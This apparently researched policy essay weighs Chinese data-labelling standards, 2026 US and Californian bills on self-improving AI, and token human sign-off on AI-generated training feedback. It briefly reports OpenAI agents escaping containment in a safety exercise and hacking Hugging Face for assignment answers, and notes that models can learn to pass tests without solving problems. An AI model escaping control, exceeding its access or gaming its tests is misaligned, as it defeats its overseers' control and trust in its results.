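This test checks only for illegal and unhealthy content, so it doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. A dataset that wrongly preferred bleach to cold water for cleaning every wool rug could pass with a perfect score. The number of human checks stays at 4,000 regardless of the dataset's size, which keeps the test affordable for a developer with billions of documents.

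A third standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning and explicitly permits material written by AI. Developers that collect the output of a generative AI service must record the provider, the version and the date. If they train on AI-generated content, they must have a procedure for finding false information that could mislead the model. The standard also recommends checking whether prompts, labels and data distilled from other models conform to human values, but doesn't require a person to do the checking.

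### Legal force

The "T" in GB/T means that a standard is recommended, so a developer can depart from the per-item rule without automatically breaking the law. Tech Jacks Solutions contrasts the labelling and service standards with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on marking AI-generated content.

The binding rules are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. Article 8 requires providers to write clear labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, spot-check their accuracy, and train and supervise labelling staff. It does not require anyone to approve each label, so the per-item rule in the 2025 standards is much stricter.

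English translations differ on whether Article 8 covers AI labels. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of an online collection of AI laws, applies the Article "when manual tagging is conducted". Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* applies it "if data annotation is used", without mentioning manual work. On the first reading, a developer that used only AI labels would have no duties under Article 8. The second reading fits better with the 2025 standards, which define annotation as either manual or automated.

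The recommended standards matter mostly because of a procedure called filing. Article 17 of the Measures requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. According to its introduction, the service standard is mainly for these services and supports filing, testing and evaluation. It also refers to the labelling standard for annotation. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China therefore has a strong practical reason to follow both standards, even though neither is compulsory.

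Article 19 also lets inspectors ask providers to explain their labelling rules. Where no other law specifies a penalty, authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), by the accounting firm PwC, notes that the final Measures dropped the fines proposed in an earlier draft and put correction first.

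It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply the standards. In its introduction to the service standard, CSET doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. Under this pressure, companies seem especially likely to neglect per-item review, because it takes the most staff time and an outsider can verify little beyond the log.

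### How Chinese developers label data

There is little public evidence on whether developers follow the per-item rule. The most detailed account of labelling practice is *数据标注产业发展研究报告*, an industry report led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute. It came out in August 2025, after the standards were published, but it can show only what developers were doing before the standards took effect.

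At that time, people still did most of the labelling in China. CAICT says fully automatic labelling is efficient but needs human review when the work is complex or finely detailed. Leading companies controlled quality by combining cross-checking with AI inspection, which resembles the hybrid method in clause 8.1. The industry employed 58,000 people in the seven cities that the government had chosen as labelling bases.

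CAICT also concluded that methods like DeepSeek's reduce the demand for traditional labelling. It credits DeepSeek with a new approach of generating training data automatically, filtering it with software and using feedback from human experts to maintain quality. For its R1 model, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 training samples that involved reasoning and 200,000 that did not.

The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce (中国电子商会) was preparing its own guide to compliance in data labelling. The drafting note, *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), lists uncontrolled label quality among the industry's long-standing problems. The drafters included Ant Group, which had also worked on both national standards, and the Shanghai company of Appen, a large labelling firm. They wanted a low-cost solution, which suggests that cost was an obstacle even for companies that knew the rules well.

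### How long per-item review would take

Reviewing every item is practical only for some datasets. A reviewer who spends one minute per item and works 2,000 hours a year could review 120,000 items in that year. The one-minute figure is an assumption, since a short answer could take less time and a long report or a piece of software might take an hour.

| Items for a person to approve | Number | Hours | Working years |
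|---|---|---|---|
| 200 safety items for each of 31 risks | 6,200 | 103 | 0.05 |
| AI comparisons on harm in the 2022 Constitutional AI experiment | 182,831 | 3,047 | 1.5 |
| 3% of ten million graded answers | 300,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 30% of ten million graded answers | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 25 |
| All of ten million graded answers | 10,000,000 | 166,667 | 83 |

Anthropic could have managed to review the 2022 comparisons. A team of ten would have finished in about two months, and the human comparisons on helpfulness in that experiment would have taken 2,255 hours at the same speed. But the review would have removed much of the reason for using AI feedback. Bai and colleagues wanted to change the assistant's objectives without collecting new human labels each time. Under per-item review, every revision of the principles that led to a new set of comparisons would have required another 3,000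 hours. The comparisons all concerned harm, so the Chinese standards would place nearly all of them in the strict class. The rule is therefore most burdensome for the use that Anthropic developed constitution-based training for.

Reviewing ten million answers would take 83 years of work, but a company could divide it among many people. The 58,000 workers at China's labelling bases could finish in about three hours each, if they all had the right training. The total also falls to 2.5 years if only 3% of the answers concern safety. Large-scale AI feedback is therefore still possible under the rule, but the human work required grows with the number of judgements, which AI can now make extremely cheaply. The *Autorubric* run produced roughly 95,000 judgements for $12, and a person would need almost 1,600 hours to approve each of them.

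Delay may be a bigger problem than cost, because during reinforcement learning each group of scores changes the assistant before it writes the next group of answers. The *Autorubric* run had 256 answers in each step. If one person had to approve every score before it took effect, reviewing would take more than four hours per step and over five weeks of full-time work for all 50 steps. A larger staff would shorten the delay, but expensive computers would still sit idle while people read.

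### Whether a grader's score counts as annotation

These calculations assume that the review rules apply to scores given during reinforcement learning, which they may not. The standards were plainly written with stored datasets in mind, whereas these scores exist for only a few seconds during a training run.

The literal definition of annotation favours including scores that a model grader gives during training. Clause 3.3 covers automated methods, and a score is an attribute that the grader adds to an answer. The note to clause 3.7 mentions reinforcement learning as a way to make a model less likely to produce answers like the bad examples. If a developer had a model score 10,000 answers, saved the scores and trained on them the following week, the scores would clearly be annotation. It seems odd to exempt the same scores because the developer used them immediately.

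The structure of the standards suggests that they don't cover scores an AI generates during training. Labellers submit results, reviewers approve them, arbitrators resolve disputes, and the organisation discards bad batches. This process presupposes a finished set of labels that people can inspect before training. If a reviewer rejected a batch of live scores a week later, the model would already have learned from them, and the developer would have to go back to an earlier version.

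A separate clause of the service standard, 5.1, requires developers to make the safety of the model's output one of the main measures of its quality during training. This fairly describes what a safety grader does, and the clause doesn't require human review.

Counting live scores as annotation would also restrict RLHF, the standard method of human feedback. A reviewer would have to approve every reward model score that concerned safety, even though the reward model had learned from human choices. The drafters can hardly have intended this, so the narrower reading is more plausible, although the text doesn't settle the matter.

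On the narrower reading, developers can easily avoid per-item review. Suppose a company wants an AI model to judge whether answers are harmful. If the model compares pairs of answers and the company stores the results to train a reward model, those comparisons are annotation, and a person must approve each one. If the same model instead applies the same principles to each answer during reinforcement learning, no one has to approve its judgments, even though the AI has at least as much influence over the assistant being trained and people have less. The company would then have a reason to choose the method with less human involvement, which is contrary to the rule's purpose.

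Most of the remaining human checks would take place after the model is finished. The service standard requires people to examine the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of those answers must be free of all 31 risks. People must also check its responses to at least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. These checks require at least 1,600 human judgements, or about 27 hours of work at one minute each, regardless of how many AI scores were used in training.

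## The case that strict wording would block AI feedback

China recommends that every safety label be approved, and developers may check other labels by sampling. Another legislature could require approval of all feedback. The argument against such a law is that it would forbid AI feedback outright, or make it so slow and legally risky that developers would give it up.

Courts usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, and in ordinary English a model's score is not human feedback. An unclear law could have much the same effect as a strict one, because when penalties are severe, lawyers will probably advise against any training method that is only arguably legal. Under one American bill from 2026, a company could be dissolved for violations, and individuals could be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

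Blocking AI feedback would also harm safety. If an assistant starts giving dangerous medical advice, a developer that uses constitution-based training can rewrite a principle and have a model produce new comparisons under it. With human labels, the developer would have to give its labellers new instructions and wait for their choices. Outsiders can also read and criticise a constitution more easily than the preferences of 40 contractors, which are scattered over thousands of comparisons.

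Some work may also be too hard for people to judge. A labeller who can't follow a long computer program can't tell which of two versions is safer, so a law that accepted only human judgements would leave the developer with guesses. Because the law wouldn't affect pretraining, where models acquire much of their knowledge, a company could go on building more capable models while losing one of its methods for making them behave well.

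### Four sample clauses

How much of this would happen depends on the wording. The four clauses below are illustrations, not taken from any law or bill, and run roughly from strictest to loosest. "Covered model" means whichever models the legislature wants to regulate.

1. The natural-persons clause: "All feedback used to train a covered model must come from natural persons."
2. The per-item clause: "A natural person must approve each item of feedback before a developer uses it to train a covered model."
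3. The oversight clause: "Developers must train covered models under human oversight."
4. The self-improvement clause: "No AI model may improve itself or another AI model without human approval."

| Clause | AI-assisted evaluation | AI feedback | Constitution-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-persons | Allowed with critiques; doubtful with suggested scores | Barred | Comparisons barred; self-revision doubtful |
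| Per-item | Allowed | Stored labels allowed; live scores barred in practice | Stored labels and revisions allowed; live scores barred in practice |
| Oversight | Allowed | Doubtful | Doubtful, but easier to defend |
| Self-improvement | Allowed | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The natural-persons clause bars AI feedback because a model makes the comparison. It still allows most AI-assisted evaluation. If a labeller reads a note that bleach damages wool and then chooses between the two answers about the rug, the labeller has made the choice. But if the software fills in a score and the labeller only confirms it, a regulator could reasonably say that the feedback came from the model.

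Constitution-based training has two stages, and the clause might treat them differently. In the first, the assistant criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the developer trains it on the new versions. A rewritten answer is an example to imitate rather than a judgement, so the developer could argue that it isn't feedback. The second stage uses AI comparisons of answers, which the clause bars. The clause might then permit the first stage, which uses no human labels, and forbid the second, which more closely resembles RLHF.

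A literal reading of a natural-persons clause would bar even RLHF, which its drafters would presumably want to protect. In RLHF, a reward model rather than a person scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, so the scores come from a machine, as they do in training on AI feedback.

The oversight clause is also uncertain, but because "human oversight" has no settled meaning in training. If the term means what it does in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems in use, a developer could comply by having competent staff who monitor the training run and can stop it. If it means that people must see the feedback itself, a developer would not comply by using AI feedback that nobody samples. Constitution-based training is easier to defend because people write the principles, which Bai and colleagues described as human oversight in 2022.

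The self-improvement clause requires the least human involvement if one approval can cover a whole training run. An executive could then comply fully by approving a run with ten million AI scores once. If every update to the model counts as an improvement and needs its own approval, the clause is about as strict as the per-item clause. The self-improvement clause also covers much more than feedback, because a model also improves another model when it removes poor web pages before pretraining or fixes a bug in the training software.

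### Scores during reinforcement learning

The per-item clause looks moderate because it lets a model do the judging, as long as a person approves each result. This approval is workable for stored comparisons, such as Anthropic's in 2022, but not for scores that a grader gives while the assistant is learning.

In reinforcement learning, each round of scores changes the assistant before it writes its next answers, so a person can't review the complete set of scores until training is over.

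Correcting a score afterwards is also harder than correcting a stored label. In one common method, the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average score for the same prompt:

push on an answer = its score − average score for that prompt

A positive push on an answer makes similar answers more likely, and a negative push makes them less likely. For example, an assistant might write four answers about a wine stain, and the grader might wrongly give the highest score to the one that recommends bleach.

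| Answer | Score given | Push | Corrected score | Corrected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use bleach | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Blot with cold water | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Call a cleaner | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Scrub with hot water | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Correcting the bleach score lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.3, which changes all four pushes even though the grader made only one mistake. The wrong score made the assistant more likely to recommend bleach and less likely to suggest a cleaner, and taught it nothing about cold water. Because the assistant was then more likely to mention bleach, the grader scored a different set of answers in the next step than it otherwise would have. To correct the mistake afterwards, the developer would have to repeat all the training that followed it.

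A developer could comply in other ways, but each has drawbacks. It could stop after every step until a person has approved the scores, which would stretch even a small run over weeks. It could also train in rounds, in which the assistant writes 10,000 answers, a model scores them, people approve the scores, and the developer then updates the assistant. This is feasible and would give people a finished batch to examine. But the assistant would learn from many answers it wrote before the latest corrections, and a run with hundreds of small updates would shrink to a few large ones.

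The reviewer's task is also poorly defined. A reviewer can agree or disagree with a comparison, but it's much less clear what it means to approve a score of 0.62, or whether a reviewer who would have given 0.58 should reject it.

Per-item approval is therefore possible in principle, but it would end continuous scoring as developers now practise it. A legislature could avoid this by limiting "item of feedback" to stored labels, though that would leave the same gap as the narrower reading of the Chinese standards.

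### Software tests and other automatic checks

The natural-persons clause would also forbid some feedback that involves no AI judge. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to write a function that counts the days between two dates. A program tests the function on 20 pairs of dates for which the developer knows the answer. The program then gives a reward of 1 if the function passes all 20 tests and 0 otherwise.

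A person may have written the tests, but no person judges the function, so the reward doesn't come from a natural person. The same is true when a program compares a mathematical answer with an answer key, checks a formal proof or determines who won a game of chess.

Replacing these checks with people would generally make the feedback worse. A person who reads the date function could easily overlook the leap-year error, while the test catches it every time. Tests can also fail, since an assistant may learn to pass them without solving the problem. The usual remedy is to write better tests, and having a person read every verdict would not improve the tests.

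The per-item clause has a milder version of the same problem. It allows automatic checks but requires a person to approve each "pass" or "fail", even when the check only confirms that 2 equals 2.

An exemption for automatic checks would solve most of this, but the drafters would have to decide which checks it covers. A rubric for the rug question might include the criterion "recommends cold water". A developer could check it with a simple text search, which would accept an answer that says "never use cold water", or with a language model, which would probably reject that answer. The exemption would cover the text search, but if it excluded the language model, the law would favour the less accurate check.

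### Self-improving AI in the bills of 2026

The leading American bills of 2026, as their sponsors and the press describe them, contain neither a natural-persons clause nor a per-item clause, but several resemble the self-improvement clause. They mainly address recursive self-improvement, which The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes as "the process by which AI models build future AI models". AI feedback is part of that process, so whether the bills would cover it depends heavily on their definitions.

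The federal bills followed a series of incidents that summer. In the best known, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

| Bill | Main restriction | Effect on ordinary AI feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
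| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides and Harrigan) | None on training | Evaluators may ask about it | Introduced in the U.S. House |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban on recursive self-improvement until an agency approves | Doubtful | Planned, as of 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Not singled out, but the pause could stop it | Unveiled on 23 September |
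| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27 (Becker) | Limits on computing power for AI research | Allowed within limits | Introduced in California on 7 December |
| Moratorium bill (McNerney) | Temporary pause on recursive self-improvement | Doubtful | Introduced in California on 7 December |
| Oversight bill (McNerney) | Continuous oversight by outside evaluators | Probably allowed | Introduced in California on 7 December |

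The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bills that have not passed by then. The Californian bills have more time. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January.

#### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) does not define or restrict self-improvement. Its closest wording to a definition describes a capability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. PolicyRisk lists the bill as H.R. 10180.

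The bill would have the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assess trends in this capability. The agreements under which federal evaluators test the most advanced models before release would also have to include a test of each model's ability to do AI research on its own. The developer would have to disclose, on request, how much it used AI to "facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model. The disclosure could include figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of that use took place "without human review", and the method behind the estimate.

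These words almost certainly cover ordinary AI feedback, because "facilitate" is a broad verb and a model that supplies the comparisons for training another model facilitates the other model's development. But this only means that an evaluator may ask about it. The bill doesn't oblige a developer to sign a testing agreement, and a developer that signs one may use as much AI feedback as before.

The bill also leaves "human review" undefined. If a model gives ten million scores and staff read a random sample of 10,000, the developer could report that 99.9% of the scores had no human review. It could also report that all of them had it, because the sample was drawn from the whole set. The request for a method would at least let evaluators see how the developer had counted.

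The sponsors' concerns are broader than the text of their bill. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, quotes the California Democrat as warning that small glitches can grow into major security risks when people "let machines train machines". That phrase fairly describes AI feedback. Yet he and his Republican co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, chose to measure the practice rather than forbid it.

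#### The Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, proposed a bill to ban models that "recursively self-improve" or that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC, that both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

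AI feedback could plausibly count as recursive self-improvement. Claude ranks possible answers to produce training data for later Claude models, and each new version can do the same for the next. If a better judge produces a better assistant, and that assistant becomes the next judge, each improvement leads to another.

The case against is that the loop still needs employees to write the constitution, start the training run, test the result and decide whether to release it. A definition that required the model to carry out the whole cycle on its own would therefore exclude present-day AI feedback. In the reported wording, "on their own" applies to changes in objectives and controls, but it's unclear whether it also applies to self-improvement. The wording is a journalist's, so its grammar can't settle a legal question, but a statute would need to be much more precise.

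The ban on models that change their own objectives is less likely to block AI feedback. Constitution-based training changes a model's objectives, and a model produces much of the data, but people choose the new objectives. It is therefore hard to describe this training as a model changing its objectives on its own.

Khanna's planned agency would license the training of frontier models and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. So even if the ban covered AI feedback, a company could apply to use it. The risk would mostly be in the period before the agency was ready, when nobody could grant approval. Stan also reports that employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

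#### The ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines the systems it targets by what they can do. According to their summary, it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

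This definition doesn't depend on whether a model's feedback came from people or AI. A weak chatbot trained entirely by another model would be legal, while a sufficiently capable model would be illegal even if people had made every comparison. The definition is still very wide because it sets no threshold for "a broad range". A regulator could argue that the best current models already qualify.

The bill's pause on advanced AI development would have a more immediate effect, lasting until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. The pause could stop both RLHF and AI feedback, but only because it would block the training of advanced models altogether.

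Penalties for violating the ban or the pause include the forced dissolution of companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. MeriTalk reports that the bill was introduced on 3 September, but that day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders still called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill was unveiled on 23 September, with plans for a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

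#### The Californian bills

California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project among its sponsors. Despite its name, the bill mainly regulates computing power. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify those reports.

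The bill would also limit the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the limits would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would adjust them every quarter. If AI were advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control, the office could also delay the internal deployment of new models and restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, according to the same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

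A limit on computing power for automated AI research would still allow AI feedback, but the feedback might leave less computing power for other uses. Suppose a lab could use up to 20% of its computing power for automated AI research, and the model that grades answers used 1% of the lab's total. If grading counted as automated research, it would take up a twentieth of the allowance. Replacing the grader with people would free only that 1%, because the assistant would still need computing power to write the answers and learn from them.

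How training is classified could matter more. Constitution-based training that teaches an assistant to refuse to help with biological weapons looks like risk mitigation, which the bill is meant to encourage. But the same training run may also teach the assistant to write better software. A developer would have good reason to report the whole run as risk mitigation, and the independent evaluators would need a rule for deciding how much of it counts.

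The delay on new models could be the most serious restriction for AI feedback. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *RTFB* as a waiting period before developers can use new models for AI research and development. If grading counted as research and development, a lab would have to use an older model to grade its next assistant during training. Bai and colleagues cautioned that a supervising model has to keep pace with the model it supervises, which the waiting period would make harder.

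Two bills from another state senator, Jerry McNerney, come closer to the sample clauses. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. It appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as "an outright moratorium". Its effect on AI feedback depends almost entirely on how it defines self-improvement. A definition that covers any process in which AI models help to build later models would include AI feedback, while one limited to research that AI carries out without people would exclude most of it.

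McNerney's other bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. Unlike Article 14, which concerns the period of use, it would apply while developers are building a model. Of these proposals, it is the closest to the oversight clause. Outside evaluators could probably meet this requirement by inspecting the grader, its results and the developer's safeguards. The bill would create the same conflict as per-item approval only if "continuous" meant that someone had to follow each judgement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers presented the moratorium and stronger human oversight as parts of one package.

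### How broadly courts might read "human feedback"

The case against strict wording depends on courts applying it literally, which they might not do. Courts generally try to avoid readings with absurd results, and reading a law on human feedback to prohibit RLHF would clearly be absurd. If a law carries criminal penalties, American courts also apply the rule of lenity, which resolves serious doubts about the law's meaning in the defendant's favour. A developer that had relied on a reasonable reading of "self-improve" would have a decent defence, although many companies would rather change their methods than test it at trial.

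To find that RLHF satisfies the strict wording, a court would have to accept that people can give feedback indirectly, through a reward model trained on their choices. A developer that used AI feedback could then argue that its feedback also comes indirectly from people, because people wrote the constitution and the judging model learned from human writing and often from human comparisons.

When a machine marks a multiple-choice test from a teacher's answer key, most people would say that the teacher set the marks, because the key determines every one of them. If the teacher instead told an assistant to give high marks to essays that a wise person would admire, the marks would be largely the assistant's. Software tests and rubrics with specific criteria are close to the multiple-choice test. The 2022 constitution is closer to the essays, because the model had to judge which answer a "wise,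 ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give and decide what that meant.

A reward model falls in between. No one wrote down its standard, but its developer trained it specifically to predict the choices of identifiable people and can measure how often it succeeds. A court could rely on this difference to allow RLHF but prohibit AI feedback. The broad reading is therefore a good defence of RLHF and software tests but a weaker one of a model that applies general principles, so a legislature that wants to allow AI feedback would do better to permit it explicitly.

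### Sponsors who want a bar

Some legislators may find a bar on AI feedback acceptable. Becker said of self-improving AI that "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back". Mowshowitz, who supports SB 27, acknowledges that it could seriously slow progress in AI capabilities and writes, "That's the point." People who hold this view will not drop a clause just because it makes training slower or more expensive.

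The better objection to a natural-persons clause is that feedback is a poor target. A company could comply by hiring more labellers for post-training and still have AI models write its code, design its experiments and run them. Those activities are closer to what the sponsors fear than a model comparing two answers to an everyday question. The clause would also block the use of AI feedback to train assistants to refuse dangerous requests.

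The think tank IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests a more selective approach. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources into safer automation or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Ordinary AI feedback would face limits only if analysis showed it was dangerous, and some of it might qualify as the safety work the policy aims to encourage.

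## The case that the rule would be met by token sign-off

Developers facing a strict human-involvement clause might keep using AI feedback and have someone approve the results. Token sign-off is human approval that satisfies the wording of a rule without any real examination. If it were enough to comply, the clause would add paperwork to training without changing the models.

A reviewer affects training only by changing or rejecting something. A rough formula gives the effect of a review:

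mistakes removed = labels × share that are wrong × share examined × share of examined mistakes caught

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the 182,831 AI comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 experiment were wrong. A reviewer who examined all of them and caught half the mistakes would remove about 9,100. A reviewer who examined 2% of them and caught half the mistakes in that sample would remove about 180. Either reviewer could mark all 182,831 entries in the log as reviewed.

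### Routes to token sign-off

A developer could end up with token sign-off in at least four ways, and each fits one or more of the sample clauses.

| Route | Record it leaves | Clause it might satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves a whole AI-labelled dataset | A signature and a date | Oversight; self-improvement |
| Reviewers see a proposed label and a button | One approval per item | Per-item |
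| An executive signs the constitution | A signed document | Oversight |
| Hired annotators paste in a model's answer | What looks like ordinary human feedback | Natural-persons |

In the first route, a model labels 200,000 pairs of answers, and a manager spends a few minutes confirming on a summary page that no labels are missing, then signs. The manager may not have read any of the comparisons. This might not even count as evasion under the self-improvement clause, which arguably requires only one approval.

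The second route depends on the design of the screen. To review the comparison about the rug properly, a person needs the question, both answers and an easy way to disagree. A developer could instead show only the words "Answer A preferred" and an "Approve" button. It could also require a written explanation for every rejection, so that disagreeing takes several minutes instead of the second it takes to agree. Paying reviewers by the item would push them further towards agreeing.

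The third route involves some human influence if people wrote the constitution. The problem is that a company could present a signature on that document as human feedback on the comparisons. A principle that favours safe and accurate advice doesn't show whether the model applying it will reject an answer that recommends bleach for wool. Someone has to check the model's choices to find that out.

In the fourth route, the developer may be deceived rather than at fault. It pays for human judgements but receives a model's judgements under a person's name. This is arguably worse than openly using AI feedback, because the developer doesn't know which model made the judgements or what instructions it was given.

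### Rules that ask only for a person

Governments have required human involvement in automated decisions for years, and their rules show how easily the wording can allow a token role. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents on risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare.

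Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green considers these the weakest because, read literally, they don't restrict a decision that has any nominal human involvement. This gives an agency a reason to add a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion, usually by noting that an official may overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input and reject rubber-stamping, but none defines "meaningful".

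Green's second criticism is that these policies make doubtful systems look acceptable. If the public believes a person is checking an algorithm, the agency faces less pressure to justify using it. A training clause could have the same effect, because legislators might stop asking how well a grader works once they hear that people approve its grades.

Green does not want agencies to let algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency first write a report that justifies using an algorithm for the decision and gives evidence that the planned human oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could proceed. Applied to model training, the first step would require a developer to show that its reviewers actually correct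 bad labels before relying on their approval.

The study is limited evidence of token sign-off because it analyses policy texts and draws on other researchers' experiments about how people use algorithms. It doesn't measure how often officials approve decisions without checking them. It also concerns decisions about individuals rather than training data. Even so, it shows that legislators have repeatedly written rules that a token reviewer could satisfy.

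### Doctors' signatures on insurance denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to reject claims without opening the patient's file. The system checked each test or procedure against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would cover it. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches, which a former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

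According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". Its chief executive told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. That statement could be true without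 contradicting ProPublica, since PXDX appears to be a list of permitted combinations rather than a model that learns. The dispute over the doctors' role is about how much they examined before they signed, regardless of what kind of software PXDX is.

At the same pace, reviewing Anthropic's 2022 comparisons would take 61 hours instead of 3,047, and reviewing ten million graded answers would take 1.7 working years instead of 83. A company could therefore afford human sign-off on every item at a very large scale, but only if reviewers didn't read the items. The high cost of proper review gives the company a strong reason to have them approve items unread.

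### Laws on physician review

Before the Cigna story appeared, California law already allowed only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) describes a bill that added rules for AI, written by Josh Becker, the senator who later introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill required an insurer's software to use information about the particular patient and not to "supplant health care provider decisionmaking". The committee cited a lawsuit accusing another insurer, UnitedHealth, of using an algorithm to cut off rehabilitative care. Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval, so they evidently regarded that requirement as more than an easy formality. The law took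 effect in January 2025.

Other states followed with different wording. Arizona required a medical director to review each denial individually. According to summaries from the American Medical Association, Nebraska's rule is narrower and Texas's is stricter.

| State | Rule for denials on medical grounds | Whether a doctor's quick click could satisfy the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | AI can't be the sole basis | Arguably |
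| California | A competent licensed clinician must make the decision | Probably not |
| Arizona | A medical director must use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on another source's recommendation | No |
| Texas | An automated system can't make the decision "wholly or partly" | No, if the software chose the outcome |

Some of the paperwork these laws require is about the reviewer rather than the review. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 Iowa law requires the organisation that reviews a claim to give the patient's provider a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications. A well-qualified doctor can still approve a denial in a second. In Arizona, medical directors no longer have to sign denials of prior authorisation by hand, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, though insurers must keep an internal record of which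 director was responsible.

Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on AI's proposals but didn't specify what that means. State rules also leave out many patients. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law generally exempts private employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance laws, and that most workers with employer insurance are in such plans.

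It is too early to know whether the newest laws have made doctors spend longer on each case. Arizona's took effect only in July 2026, and those of Colorado, Georgia and Utah start in January 2027.

### Human work done by language models

Even under a natural-persons clause, which would seem to rule out the button, people who label answers at home can ask a model what to choose. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested how common this was on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, a task they chose because it is laborious for a person and easy for a language model.

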